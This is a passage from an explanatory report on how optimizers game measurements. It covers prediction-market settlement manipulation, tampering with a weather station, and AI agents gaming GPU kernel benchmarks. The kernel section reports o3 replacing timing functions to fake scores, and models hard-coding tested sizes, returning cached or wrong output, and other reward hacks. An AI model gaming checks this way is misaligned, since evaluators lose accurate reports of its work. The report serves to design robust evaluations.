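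C(n, n/2) × [(1 − π²) / 4]^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) counts the orders in which equal numbers of buys and sells can arrive. If π is 0.3, this is 46% for two orders and 15% for ten. The chance approaches zero as n grows, because the informed traders gradually move the price away from its starting level.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same price feed, increased the final imbalance on Binance by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on prices and no reversal. The gap between these results and those for the five-minute contract is larger than the extra ten minutes would suggest. If prices move randomly, a price typically moves √3, or about 1.7, times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, so a near tie is only about 42% less likely. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute launch, when fewer traders may have known the method. Later, reversals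 were deeper when contracts of both lengths ended at the same moment. A longer contract therefore seems safer, but this comparison probably overstates how much safer.

### Averaging the settlement price

The study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 7 August Polymarket stopped using single readings and began to settle the five-minute contract on a time-weighted average over 30 seconds, which it extended to 60 seconds a week later. This average gives every second equal weight, regardless of trading volume. The starting price is now an average too.

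Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the change, a push against a favourite with at least a 90% chance of winning succeeded 27% of the time, while such favourites lost only 0.7% of normal periods. Under the new rule, pushes succeeded 2.5% of the time and favourites lost 2.0% of normal periods. The extra imbalance in the last ten seconds fell from 30% to 13%, and the study no longer detected extra price movement.

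The researchers also followed 921 wallets that met the profit test before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but made only $8,000 after the change. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat without it, because the test selected wallets for their past profits. Press attention may also have scared some traders off, as only 323 of the wallets were still active. The disappearance of the upsets is stronger evidence that averaging worked, because it does not depend on how the researchers chose the wallets.

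The arithmetic is simple. To shift an average, a trader has to displace the price by

displacement = desired shift × length of window / time held.

A trader who wants to shift a 60-second average by $20 but can hold the price for only 6 seconds must move it by 20 × 60 / 6 = $200, ten times as much as for a single reading. The cost rises faster than the displacement. In a rough model where other traders sell more coins per second the higher the price goes, and the manipulator loses the full displacement on every coin bought, the cost is proportional to displacement² × time held.

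| Settlement price | Time held | Displacement needed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 1 second | $20 | 1 |
| 60-second average | 60 seconds | $20 | 60 |
| 60-second average | 30 seconds | $40 | 120 |
| 60-second average | 10 seconds | $120 | 360 |
| 60-second average | 6 seconds | $200 | 600 |

The cheapest way to move the average is to push the price slightly for the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found that some trading had moved earlier in the window, but it was not concentrated in undecided periods. They also found that the periods with the most lopsided trading over the full minute did not transfer more money than others. Traders had not found a profitable way to game the average by the end of October.

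That could change if traders held more contracts, because the profit from a push depends on the number of contracts, while its cost depends on the bitcoin market. In the rough model, a trader would need 60 times as many contracts to have the same incentive under the average as under the single reading. This is a reason to limit position sizes as well, which Dai and colleagues mention as another remedy, along with ending the contract at a random moment.

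Because the contracts run back to back, a trader could also, in principle, profit twice from one push. The average that ends one contract is also the starting price of the next. If a push raises it, "up" becomes more likely to win the contract that is ending. Once the price falls back, "down" becomes more likely to win the next one. Polymarket lists each contract hours in advance, so a trader could hold both positions. Leaving a gap between contracts would prevent this.

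The type of average also matters. CME Group, a large US exchange operator, settles its hourly contracts on a volume-weighted average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Suppose one coin normally trades each second, and a manipulator buys 30 more within six seconds, raising the price by $50 during that time. Of the 90 coins traded that minute, 36 trade at the higher price. Those six seconds therefore count for 40% of the average instead of 10%, and the average rises by $20. The manipulator has to buy many coins to do this, and a time-weighted average would give those purchases no extra weight.

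Averaging also makes the reading less current. If real news raises bitcoin's price by $20 ten seconds before the end of a sixty-second average, the average rises by only $3.33. The first fifty seconds of prices are already known by then, so fast traders often know the result before slower ones do. This is a modest drawback for a five-minute bet, but a lender that uses an average to value collateral may notice a real collapse in price too late.

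An auction can serve the same purpose as an average by combining many people's orders into one price. Dai and colleagues consider new options on the Nasdaq-100 index fairly safe because they settle on prices from Nasdaq's closing auction. An auction alone is not enough, as Athena's case shows, because its price can follow a few thin trades just before the close. But an index of 100 large companies is much harder to move than one lightly traded stock.

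### Contracts on a weather station's thermometer

Payouts on weather contracts depend on a physical sensor. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, lists daily contracts on the next day's high temperature in various cities. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes them as a series of consecutive ranges, such as 82–83 °F, each with its own yes-or-no bet. With ranges that narrow, an ordinary sensor error of 1 °F can change which contract pays.

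*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) attributes the appeal of weather markets to how little control people have over the weather. But a contract pays according to the reading at a particular place, and somebody may be able to tamper with the instrument there.

France's weather service, Météo-France, suspects that someone tampered with its equipment at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris. The equipment recorded sudden rises in temperature, followed by quick falls, on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. The agency told DL News that it had complained to the police, based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians had inspected the station. It puts the Polymarket bets at about $1.4 million, with more than twice the usual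 amount on each day.

A few new Polymarket accounts won large sums on those dates, which is suspicious but does not show who interfered with the station or how. Michigan Public (2026), which carried a report by the broadcaster NPR, describes online guesses that someone used a lighter or a hairdryer, but no authority had confirmed either. It also shows the readings next to those of another Paris sensor, which did not record the same spike. The evidence therefore consists of an official complaint, physical findings and the second sensor's readings, but not a court's conclusion.

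If somebody did heat the thermometer, it may have correctly measured the temperature of the air around it. In this respect the tampering would resemble a push on bitcoin's price, which also creates a real but brief and local change. Unlike a price push, heating the air at one station has no effect on the next station, so a median of three stations would give much better protection than Chainlink's median of exchanges. If two stations read 18.0 and 18.4 °C and somebody heats the third to 22 °C, the median is only 18.4 °C.

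The daily high is also an unusually easy statistic to exploit, because one reading can determine it. Heating a sensor by 4 °C for two minutes can raise the day's high by as much as 4 °C, but it raises the 24-hour average by less than 0.01 °C. If the rules counted only temperatures that lasted for, say, half an hour, people could still bet on the high, but an intruder would have to stay at the instrument much longer.

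Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to the weather station at Le Bourget airport but, according to dev.ua, did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund the people who lost. The move replaced the suspect instrument, but the contracts still depended on a single thermometer.

In August 2026, Kalshi agreed to use data from The Weather Company as another source for verifying the results of some of its weather markets, where Gil reports that trading is on course for $1.1 billion a year. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) describes the purpose as strengthening the data behind the contracts. But if The Weather Company's figure for a location relies on the same public station, it will contain the same false reading.

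### Strategies that people wrote and strategies that programs learned

In the Athena and Mango cases, people worked out how to move the price. The Polymarket wallets are harder to classify, since the blockchain records their trades but not the software behind them. Programs may have made some of the trades that pushed the price, and some of those programs may have used machine learning. But nobody appears to have documented a live trading program that learned on its own to manipulate a settlement price.

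One reason may be how developers train such programs. A program that practises on historical prices can't discover that buying in the last ten seconds raises the settlement price, because its own trades don't affect those prices. It could learn this only in a live market or a simulator where prices respond to its orders.

Learned manipulation does occur in simulations of the latter kind. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023) gave a simulated trader outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from the simulated market's transactions. Using reinforcement learning, the trader found strategies that did worse in the market itself but gained more through the benchmark. The researchers deliberately built in this incentive, so the result shows that a program can find such a strategy when it is profitable, but not how often a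 real firm's program would face that incentive.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an Artificial Intelligence Perform Market Manipulation with Its Own Discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that produced the evolved radios, to select trading strategies for profit in an artificial market. The algorithm arrived at market manipulation, although nobody had programmed it to. Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, and the other traders in them may be slow to respond to a trick that professionals would soon notice.

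This matters for enforcement because liability often depends on what a trader intended. A legal commentary on Mondaq about the Athena case advises firms to record legitimate reasons for their trading patterns, since they may find it hard to disprove bad intent later. A firm whose program learned to push prices might have no emails about "owning the game", and its engineers might not know what the program was doing. Regulators would then have to rely on the trades themselves, as Dai and colleagues did.

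Developers can also look for manipulation before a program goes live. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to recognize spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He used examples from a simulated trader that he had programmed to spoof. He then replaced this trader with one that learned to maximize profit. The new trader discovered spoofing by itself, and Byrd used the recognition program to discourage the trader from spoofing. It still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing. The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so a detector trained on spoofing might not recognize an attempt to push the price in the last seconds before settlement.

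## Timing computer code that AI systems have optimized

When an AI system optimizes a program, the goal is to reduce the time that real hardware takes to do useful work. The score is usually a speedup, the old program's running time divided by the new one's, and it counts only if the new program's output passes a correctness check. The AI system writes the code being timed, and this code often runs in the same process as the timer, where it can interfere with the measurement directly.

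Most of the documented cases involve GPU kernels. A GPU is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units, and a kernel is a short program that many of these units run at once on different parts of the data, for instance to multiply two matrices. Large AI models spend much of their computing time in kernels, so faster ones save money and electricity. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses over half a million kilowatt-hours a day. If energy use falls in proportion to running time, cutting running time by 5% would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours a day.

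*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of how well AI models optimize GPU code. A model receives one of 250 workloads written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and tries to write kernels (GPU programs) that do the same job faster. The kernels run on real GPUs.

### Timers that stop too early

A GPU works asynchronously, so the computer's main processor puts a kernel in a queue and carries on without waiting for the result. If the timer stops at that point, it measures only how long the main processor took to submit the work. If submission takes 0.01 milliseconds (ms) and the kernel takes 4 ms, the timer reads 0.01 ms, and a kernel exactly as fast as the original appears to be 400 times faster. To avoid this, the timing program has to synchronize, which means waiting for the GPU to finish before reading the clock.

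A GPU can also have several queues, called streams, and a timer that waits for only one stream misses any work that the program has moved to another. The output may still be correct, because the GPU can finish the work before anyone checks the output. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists both faults among the common exploits that the benchmark's developers have seen, but gives no counts. A timer that waits for every stream to finish avoids both faults.

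OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 describes a more direct exploit of the clock. The research nonprofit METR asked o3 to reduce the running time of a GPU operation, and in 5 of 24 runs the model successfully tampered with the scoring. For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal time. Synchronization can't prevent this, because the replacement function doesn't have to read the clock. METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts across all tasks, so the 21% rate on this one was exceptional. That rate is uncertain because there were only 24 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 42%.

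Scanning the code for replaced timing functions could catch simple versions of this exploit, but it is safer to keep the clock in a separate process that the optimized code can't modify.

KernelBench also had an ordinary timing fault. Dozens of its original tasks took only microseconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time. Suppose starting a kernel takes 0.010 ms, and a better design cuts the computation from 0.004 to 0.002 ms. The measured time drops from 0.014 to 0.012 ms, a speedup of only 1.17 times, although the computation is twice as fast. The developers enlarged the tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 ms.

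### Skipped and remembered work

A program's running time can be measured accurately even when the program has skipped the work it was meant to do. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000-fold in early runs. After the first run, a kernel could return its stored output instead of recomputing it and still pass the correctness check. Using a new input for every timed run would prevent this.

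A kernel can also pass the check by reusing the original program's output. The checker runs the original program first, and that program's output may stay in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel is allocated the same memory and does nothing, the checker finds the right answer there. *KernelBench v0.1* lists this exploit too. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents it by keeping the original output's memory reserved until the check is over.

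Some programs inspect the chain of function calls that led to them and run one version when timed and another when checked for correctness, much like the cars that recognized an emissions test. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a detector for this trick but reports that it missed other common exploits when used alone. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some of its high speedups depended on the evaluator rather than on generally faster code.

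GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, and its developers measured how common such hacks are. To judge whether a solution was a hack, they gave GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution and the model's solution, and took the majority of several verdicts. About 30% of the solutions by leading models of 2025 were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. GSO counts a solution as a success only if it also reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup, and under that rule the rate of hacks was 1% to 5%. These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment, although the developers checked hundreds of hacks by hand while tuning the system.

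None of the four hacks described in detail changed the clock. In one, o3 made Python load a different copy of the numerical library NumPy, so the benchmark timed the wrong code. In another, GPT-5 made the exponential function look up its answers in a table covering all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. That could be a real speedup for 16-bit numbers, but other inputs gained nothing. The remaining two hacks exploited gaps in the correctness tests. A Gemini model deleted a feature that the tests did not cover, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up a check for whether row numbers were consecutive by looking only at the first, middle and last numbers. If a user requested rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, its program would return rows 0 to 4.

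### Wrong answers that pass the check

Computers round most results, and two correct programs can round differently, so correctness checks accept small differences. In January 2026, a kernel with meaningless output passed such a check at the company Wafer. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) reports that an AI agent appeared to have sped up a KernelBench task 104-fold. The kernel had to multiply matrices and then apply softmax, which turns each row of 16,384 numbers into positive values that add up to 1. It requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the GPU allowed, but the GPU's software still ran it, and it returned meaningless output after 0.020 ms.

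The average correct value was 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, and the check accepted errors of up to 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass unless some correct value was unusually large. The kernel did finish in 0.020 ms, so it gamed only the correctness check.

Wafer now runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ in any bit. This catches the memory fault, because the leftover data the kernel reads changes between runs. It would not catch a kernel that always returns zeros, and it may reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. A limit on relative error, such as 1% of each correct value, would catch both the memory fault and the kernel that returns zeros.

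In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested correctness checks on 15 correct kernels and nine that contained mistakes typical of AI. A standard check, which used one input size and a fixed tolerance, passed all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's stricter check drew input sizes at random, compared the outputs with a more precise calculation and set a tolerance for each operation. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After he added one more pair of kernels, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

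One of the faulty kernels calculates softmax in blocks and fills any unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each number, so each unused place adds 1 to the total instead of 0. For example, three zeros in a block of four should each produce 1/3, but the kernel returns 1/4. A width of 256 leaves no places unused, so the kernel makes no error. It failed 13 of 30 tests with random sizes and none of 10 with regular sizes.

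Sarkar planted the mistakes himself, so the results don't show how often AI-written kernels are wrong. Some of the mistakes also seem too easy to catch. One kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5, so for an input of 1 it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84. A check that passes this must be unusually loose, so the size-dependent mistakes are stronger evidence against standard checks.

### Training a model on measured speed

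Training a model on the score makes any trick that earns a reward more common. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. They also examined an earlier model, AutoTriton, which was rewarded only if its code carried the label that marks a Triton kernel. About 10% of its programs on KernelBench's first level were hacks, such as programs that defined a labelled kernel but never ran it.

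Liu and colleagues' system therefore records which kernels actually start. It also times each program in both of PyTorch's modes, training and evaluation, because one program had skipped the real computation in training mode. A program that starts no Triton kernel in either mode counts as incorrect and earns nothing. A correct program earns

reward = 1 + min(speedup, 3).

The cap limits the damage from a timing error by reducing the score for a false speedup of 1,000 from 1,001 points to 4. That is still more than the 3 points a real speedup of 2 earns.

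After training, 31.6% of the model's kernels on KernelBench's second level were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the original, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Liu and colleagues let the model revise each kernel repeatedly and kept the best version, the share rose to 47.8%.

A record of which kernels started does not show whether they did anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits from another training project, including a kernel that just passes along an already finished result and one whose output the program ignores. Both would appear in the record and earn credit as custom kernels despite doing no useful work, though neither falsifies the time or the answer. The project looked for such kernels by analysing the code and asking a language model to judge it.

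### Fast kernels in slower programs

A correct, accurately timed kernel may still not speed up the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprinted in *SpecBench*, measured this on 43 tasks from KernelBench. AI agents revised each kernel for 100 steps and saw only its speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a hack whenever the kernel was faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster.

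By this definition, 73.8% of the optimizations were hacks. The gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The study's definition of a hack is too broad to identify measurement gaming. Suppose a training step takes 100 ms, and one operation within it takes 2 ms. A kernel that doubles the speed of this operation saves 1 ms, so training gets only 1% faster, which timing noise can easily hide. The kernel's speedup is real, but it is a poor proxy for training speed. Other cases in the study are closer to measurement gaming, such as kernels that work only for a few input sizes or that switch off gradients, the calculations a model needs to learn. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many hacks were of each kind.

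They also tried having the agents review their own work for exploits. The hack rate was 78.5% without reviews and 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one, but 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work so much better than 10% or 20%, so the improvement may be partly luck.

Hacking can become less frequent with further optimization. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote their own software, and the researchers selected the versions that did best on non-kernel tasks. Later versions hacked less often on kernel tasks. However, the test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and training setting, and the researchers could not identify which changes were responsible.

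### Gains that vanish on new configurations

A kernel may have to handle many configurations, which differ in input size, parameters and kind of data, but a benchmark can time only a few. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined what happens to the others. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 revised kernels for scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the search kept the new version only if it scored better on the tested configurations. Gallego then timed the final kernel on a held-out configuration, which the search had never used.

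The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 (30%) did not reach that speedup. Ten were slower than the original, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results.

| Task | Speedup on tested configurations | Speedup on held-out configuration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 | Special code for degree 2, the only degree tested |
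| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | 2.95 | 0.23 | Special code for one size, a slow method for others |
| Multiplication in a binary field | 2.10 | 0.34 | A rewritten routine that runs out of fast storage under heavier use |
| Statistical sampling | 10.6 | Wrong output | Code for dimensions 8, 16 and 32 only |

The clock was accurate, and the kernels were faster on the tested configurations. The problem was the choice of what to time, as it was when regulators measured cars only on a published driving cycle. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to tuning for particular configurations, two to wrong results on untested configurations, and three to methods that suited only the tested data or sizes. The other two kernels were real improvements, but they showed no gain on the held-out configuration because memory speed already limited the original there.

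Written rules did not prevent the tuning. The instructions for the proof task forbade hard-coding parameter values. Without breaking this rule, the winning kernel read the degree while it ran and switched to special code if the degree was 2. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* relies on rules in the agent's instructions to stop exploits, whereas *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses such rules only as guidance alongside technical checks. Gallego's result favours the second approach.

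Held-out configurations work only if the model can't guess them. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. When he removed the information and repeated the search, one kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Models can also guess standard values, such as sizes that are powers of two. Testing sizes like 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels that more conventional sizes might have missed.

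Gallego also proves a limit on how far any search can inflate its score. Suppose the search learns only whether each new version beat the old one. For k rounds and N randomly drawn configurations, the measured average exceeds the true average by more than

r = B × √{[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2N)}

with a probability of at most β, where B is the range of possible scores. With ten rounds, three configurations and β = 5%, r is 1.33B. That is more than the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. To bring r down to 0.1B, the benchmark would need about 530 configurations. This is a worst-case bound and actual inflation is often smaller, but a high score on three configurations is clearly weak evidence for all the others.

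Held-out tests also expose stored answers. In one *SpecBench* task, which tested correctness rather than speed, an agent had to write a C compiler. It instead wrote a table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

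*Omokage* (2026) hides both the evaluation code and some of the test inputs from the agent from the start. For *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two language models inspected 453 kernels that still appeared faster than the original after the researchers had tightened the tests. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four as hacks, less than 1% of the kernels inspected. When the researchers had models rewrite those four without seeing the test inputs, the hacks disappeared. The audit could have missed hacks that only one of the two models noticed, but the low rate suggests that better tests prevent most hacks.

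### Comparing a time with the hardware's limit

A speedup also depends on how slow the original program was. *KernelShift* (2026) compared code written by AI agents with expert code for Arm processors. In one case, the expert code was only 1.3 times as fast as a plain version, and the agents beat it by a median factor of 6.0. On two operations where the experts had achieved speedups of 25 to 29 times, the agents' code ran at 0.57 to 0.69 times the speed of the experts' code. The agents did not game the timing, but the factor of 6.0 was due in large part to the weak expert code they were compared with.

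Comparing a kernel with the fastest time the hardware allows avoids this problem and also exposes impossible results. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 2 × 4,096³ = 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations. A processor that does 60 trillion operations a second therefore needs at least 2.3 ms. A time of 0.01 ms would require about 13,700 trillion operations a second, so it is impossible by that method.

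Some methods need fewer operations. The best known, Strassen's, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, and can repeat this within each block. A matrix of width 4,096 can be halved only 12 times, so the saving is at most a factor of (8/7)¹², or about 5. Even if the extra additions took no time, the multiplication would still take 0.46 ms. Other methods save more in theory, so any arithmetic limit applies only to a particular method.

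Memory speed sets a minimum run time that does not depend on the multiplication method. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the same multiplication on an H100, which can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 terabytes a second to or from its main memory. The arithmetic takes at least 0.14 ms by the standard method, and reading both matrices and writing the result takes about 0.03 ms. No method that reads the matrices from main memory could finish in 0.01 ms. Data left in the GPU's cache by an earlier run can make shorter times possible, so evaluators should clear the cache before each run.

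Wafer's staff noticed their false result because the time looked too short, and an automatic limit would have flagged it too. The kernel had to read 16,384² four-byte numbers, or about 1.07 gigabytes. Reading them in 0.020 ms would require 54 terabytes a second, which is 16 times the H100's memory bandwidth and far more than that of the AMD MI300X the kernel ran on.

A check against the limit can miss smaller errors. If a program takes 6 ms on the processor with the 2.3 ms limit, a false reading of 3 ms doubles the score without looking impossible. Synchronization and held-out inputs catch different faults, so a benchmark needs both of them as well as the limit check, and a clock that the tested code cannot change.

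| Exploit | Synchronization | Held-out inputs | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer stops before the GPU finishes | Prevents it | Miss it | Catches implausible times |
| Program replaces the timer | Misses it | Miss it | Catches implausible times |
| Program returns stored results | Misses it | Catch it | Catches implausible times |
| Special code for tested sizes | Misses it | Catch it if the sizes are hard to guess | Misses it |
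| Wrong output within the tolerance | Misses it | Catch some errors | Catches it if the kernel skipped most of the work |

### Code in production

AI-written kernels already run in commercial systems. *KernelEvolve* describes a system that Meta uses to write kernels for recommendation models, with speedups of up to 17 times. Developers have also merged kernels from *Kernel-Smith* into SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs that companies use to run language models.

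The exploits described above all come from benchmarks, training runs and evaluations, so their rates can't be applied to production code. A replaced timer would not help a company's servers handle more requests or lower its electricity bill. Kernels tuned to the tested sizes are a greater risk, since they can give correct results and slow down only when customers' inputs differ from the tests. Small numerical errors may also go unnoticed if the tolerance is loose. A company could look for both problems by running the new kernel on some of its servers, giving them the same mix of requests as the rest, and comparing requests completed per hour and a sample of the outputs.

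## Designing a measurement that withstands optimization, and investigating a suspect gain

In most of the cases so far, people found the weakness in a measurement only after an optimizer had exploited it. Some of these weaknesses, such as the integrator error that delayed Thompson's search, would have been easy to find in advance. Process-plant designers have long dealt with sensors that fail at random, and machine-learning researchers have studied programs that corrupt their own scores. Methods from both fields are useful here, but an optimizer can violate their assumptions.

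### Before the optimizer starts

The first step is to list every link between the target quantity and the score and mark what the optimizer can influence, even indirectly, as when pump speed affects a probe's reading. The table covers a controller that must keep chilled water at 7 °C with as little electricity as possible.

| Link | What the controller could do | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
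| Temperature probe | Change how well the water mixes around it | Mount the probe where the water is well mixed | Plant downtime |
| Converter | Nothing, unless it can write to the settings | Lock the settings | Slower recalibration |
| Log | Cause swings that fall between stored points | Keep raw readings for some days | Storage |
| Electricity meter | Shift work to equipment that the meter doesn't cover | Meter the whole plant | More meters |
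| Formula | Meet the limit on average but break it for short periods | Score the worst periods too | A noisier score |

Few owners will pay for every precaution, so it makes sense to start with the parts of the measurement where an error would raise the score most. For example, metering an unmetered 60 kW pump matters more than refining a slightly coarse log.

The next step is an independent check, such as a reference thermometer with its own recorder. Sending a technician with a portable instrument costs less than installing a permanent one but may miss the problem. If the water is too warm in a fifth of all hours, ten visits at random times have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. If it is too warm in one hour in a hundred, the chance is only about 10%. Whichever instrument the engineers choose, they should use it only to accept or reject a finished controller. If they use it to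 pick the best of a dozen controllers, its readings become part of the score being optimized.

Physical limits can flag impossible results automatically, as the hardware limit does for computer code. Cooling water to 7 °C while releasing the heat at 35 °C takes at least (35 − 7) / (273 + 7) = 0.1 units of work per unit of heat removed. A load of 1,000 tons is 3,517 kW, so no plant can meet it with less than about 350 kW. This limit catches only large errors. A plant that just meets the Singapore code uses 700 kW for that load, so a false saving of 12% would still leave it far above the limit. A limit based on the manufacturer's performance curves would catch smaller errors but would also flag some real improvements.

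Somebody should try to raise the score without improving anything. They can score a controller known to be useless, or add a false 1 °C offset to one sensor's data and see whether it triggers an alarm. This testing takes up plant time. Designers tend to test only the weaknesses they have already thought of, so it is better to give the job to someone who did not build the measurement.

### Separate sensors for control and safety

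Refineries and chemical plants often have a second set of sensors that the controller does not use. IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the basic control system, which keeps the process running normally, from the safety instrumented system, which acts when a reading crosses a limit. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, it must be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system (IEC, 2003). The commission revised the standard in 2017 (IEC, *Functional safety*, 2017).

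For example, if a tank's control and safety systems share one level sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps filling the tank and the safety system doesn't stop it. The 2003 edition therefore forbids sharing a device when its failure would both cause the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. It also calls for designers to consider whether one cause could disable several layers of protection, and gives the example of plugging, which can affect both relief valves and sensors.

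The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, describes several degrees of separation between control and safety systems, ranging from separate networks, software and often suppliers to a single shared controller. The guide reports that designs with a shared network are increasingly common, and warns that security risks grow with integration. Engineers using a learning controller should check whether its software could reach the safety system's settings through a shared network or workstation.

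Separate wiring does not help if both sensors sit in the same badly mixed stretch of pipe. Safety limits are also usually far from normal operating conditions, so a safety system may never react to water that is 1 °C too warm. But its sensors already exist, so using their log as an independent check takes little extra work, and the check stays independent as long as nobody adds the log to the score.

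### Two-out-of-three voting

For important safety functions, plants often install three sensors and act when at least two agree. A single sensor stuck at a safe or dangerous reading then can't prevent a needed shutdown or cause a false one. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, this arrangement fails dangerously only if two sensors fail dangerously.

If each sensor has a probability p of having failed when the plant needs it, and failures are independent, the probability that the vote fails is

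3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with a single sensor.

But sensors can fail together, for instance because a technician calibrated all three against the same faulty reference. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. If a tenth of each sensor's failures affect all three at once, these shared failures add 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. Independent failures now contribute slightly less, about 0.024%, so the total is about 0.12%, four times the original figure.

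Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. With five sensors and a majority of three, independent failures would defeat the vote only about 0.001% of the time, but shared failures would still add 0.1%. More frequent testing helps somewhat. The formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) has one term that grows with the square of the failure rate and another, for shared causes, that is proportional to the rate. If repairs are quick, testing twice as often cuts the first term to about a quarter but the second only to half. Using sensors that work on different principles reduces the proportion of failures that are shared, but requires more spare parts and training.

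The share of one tenth used here is only an illustration. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives shares based on operating experience in the petroleum industry.

### Why voting fails against a search

These calculations describe faults that occur regardless of what the controller does, but a controller can also cause a shared error. For example, three working probes might sit side by side in a pipe, just after the point where water from two chillers meets. If the controller chooses certain pump speeds, the colder stream flows past all three probes before it mixes with the warmer one. The probes all read 7 °C although the mixed water is at 8 °C, and voting does not detect the error because they agree.

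A low failure rate also doesn't mean that a search is unlikely to find such an error. Suppose 0.12% of the controller's possible settings make at least two probes read too low. A setting chosen at random will almost certainly be harmless, but a search that tries 1,000 random settings has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that isn't. If the false reading produces the best score, the search keeps that setting, and the vote is then wrong all the time instead of 0.12% of the time. The share of settings that cause false readings also differs from the share of time that sensors are broken, and reliability data don't measure the former.

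### The theory of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem mathematically. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learning program sees only C(s, R(s)), where the function C can distort the reward differently in every state. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot sees the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

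If the distortion C can be anything, no program can reliably learn what to do. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the distortion changes to compensate, so the program receives the same numbers in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a strategy that does well in one does badly in the other. The chiller trial was similarly ambiguous, because its log would look the same whichever sensor was wrong.

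A program can settle on a distorted measurement even when distortions are known to be rare. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which even a program that treated the reward only as evidence of the true reward entered a corrupt state and stayed there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading.

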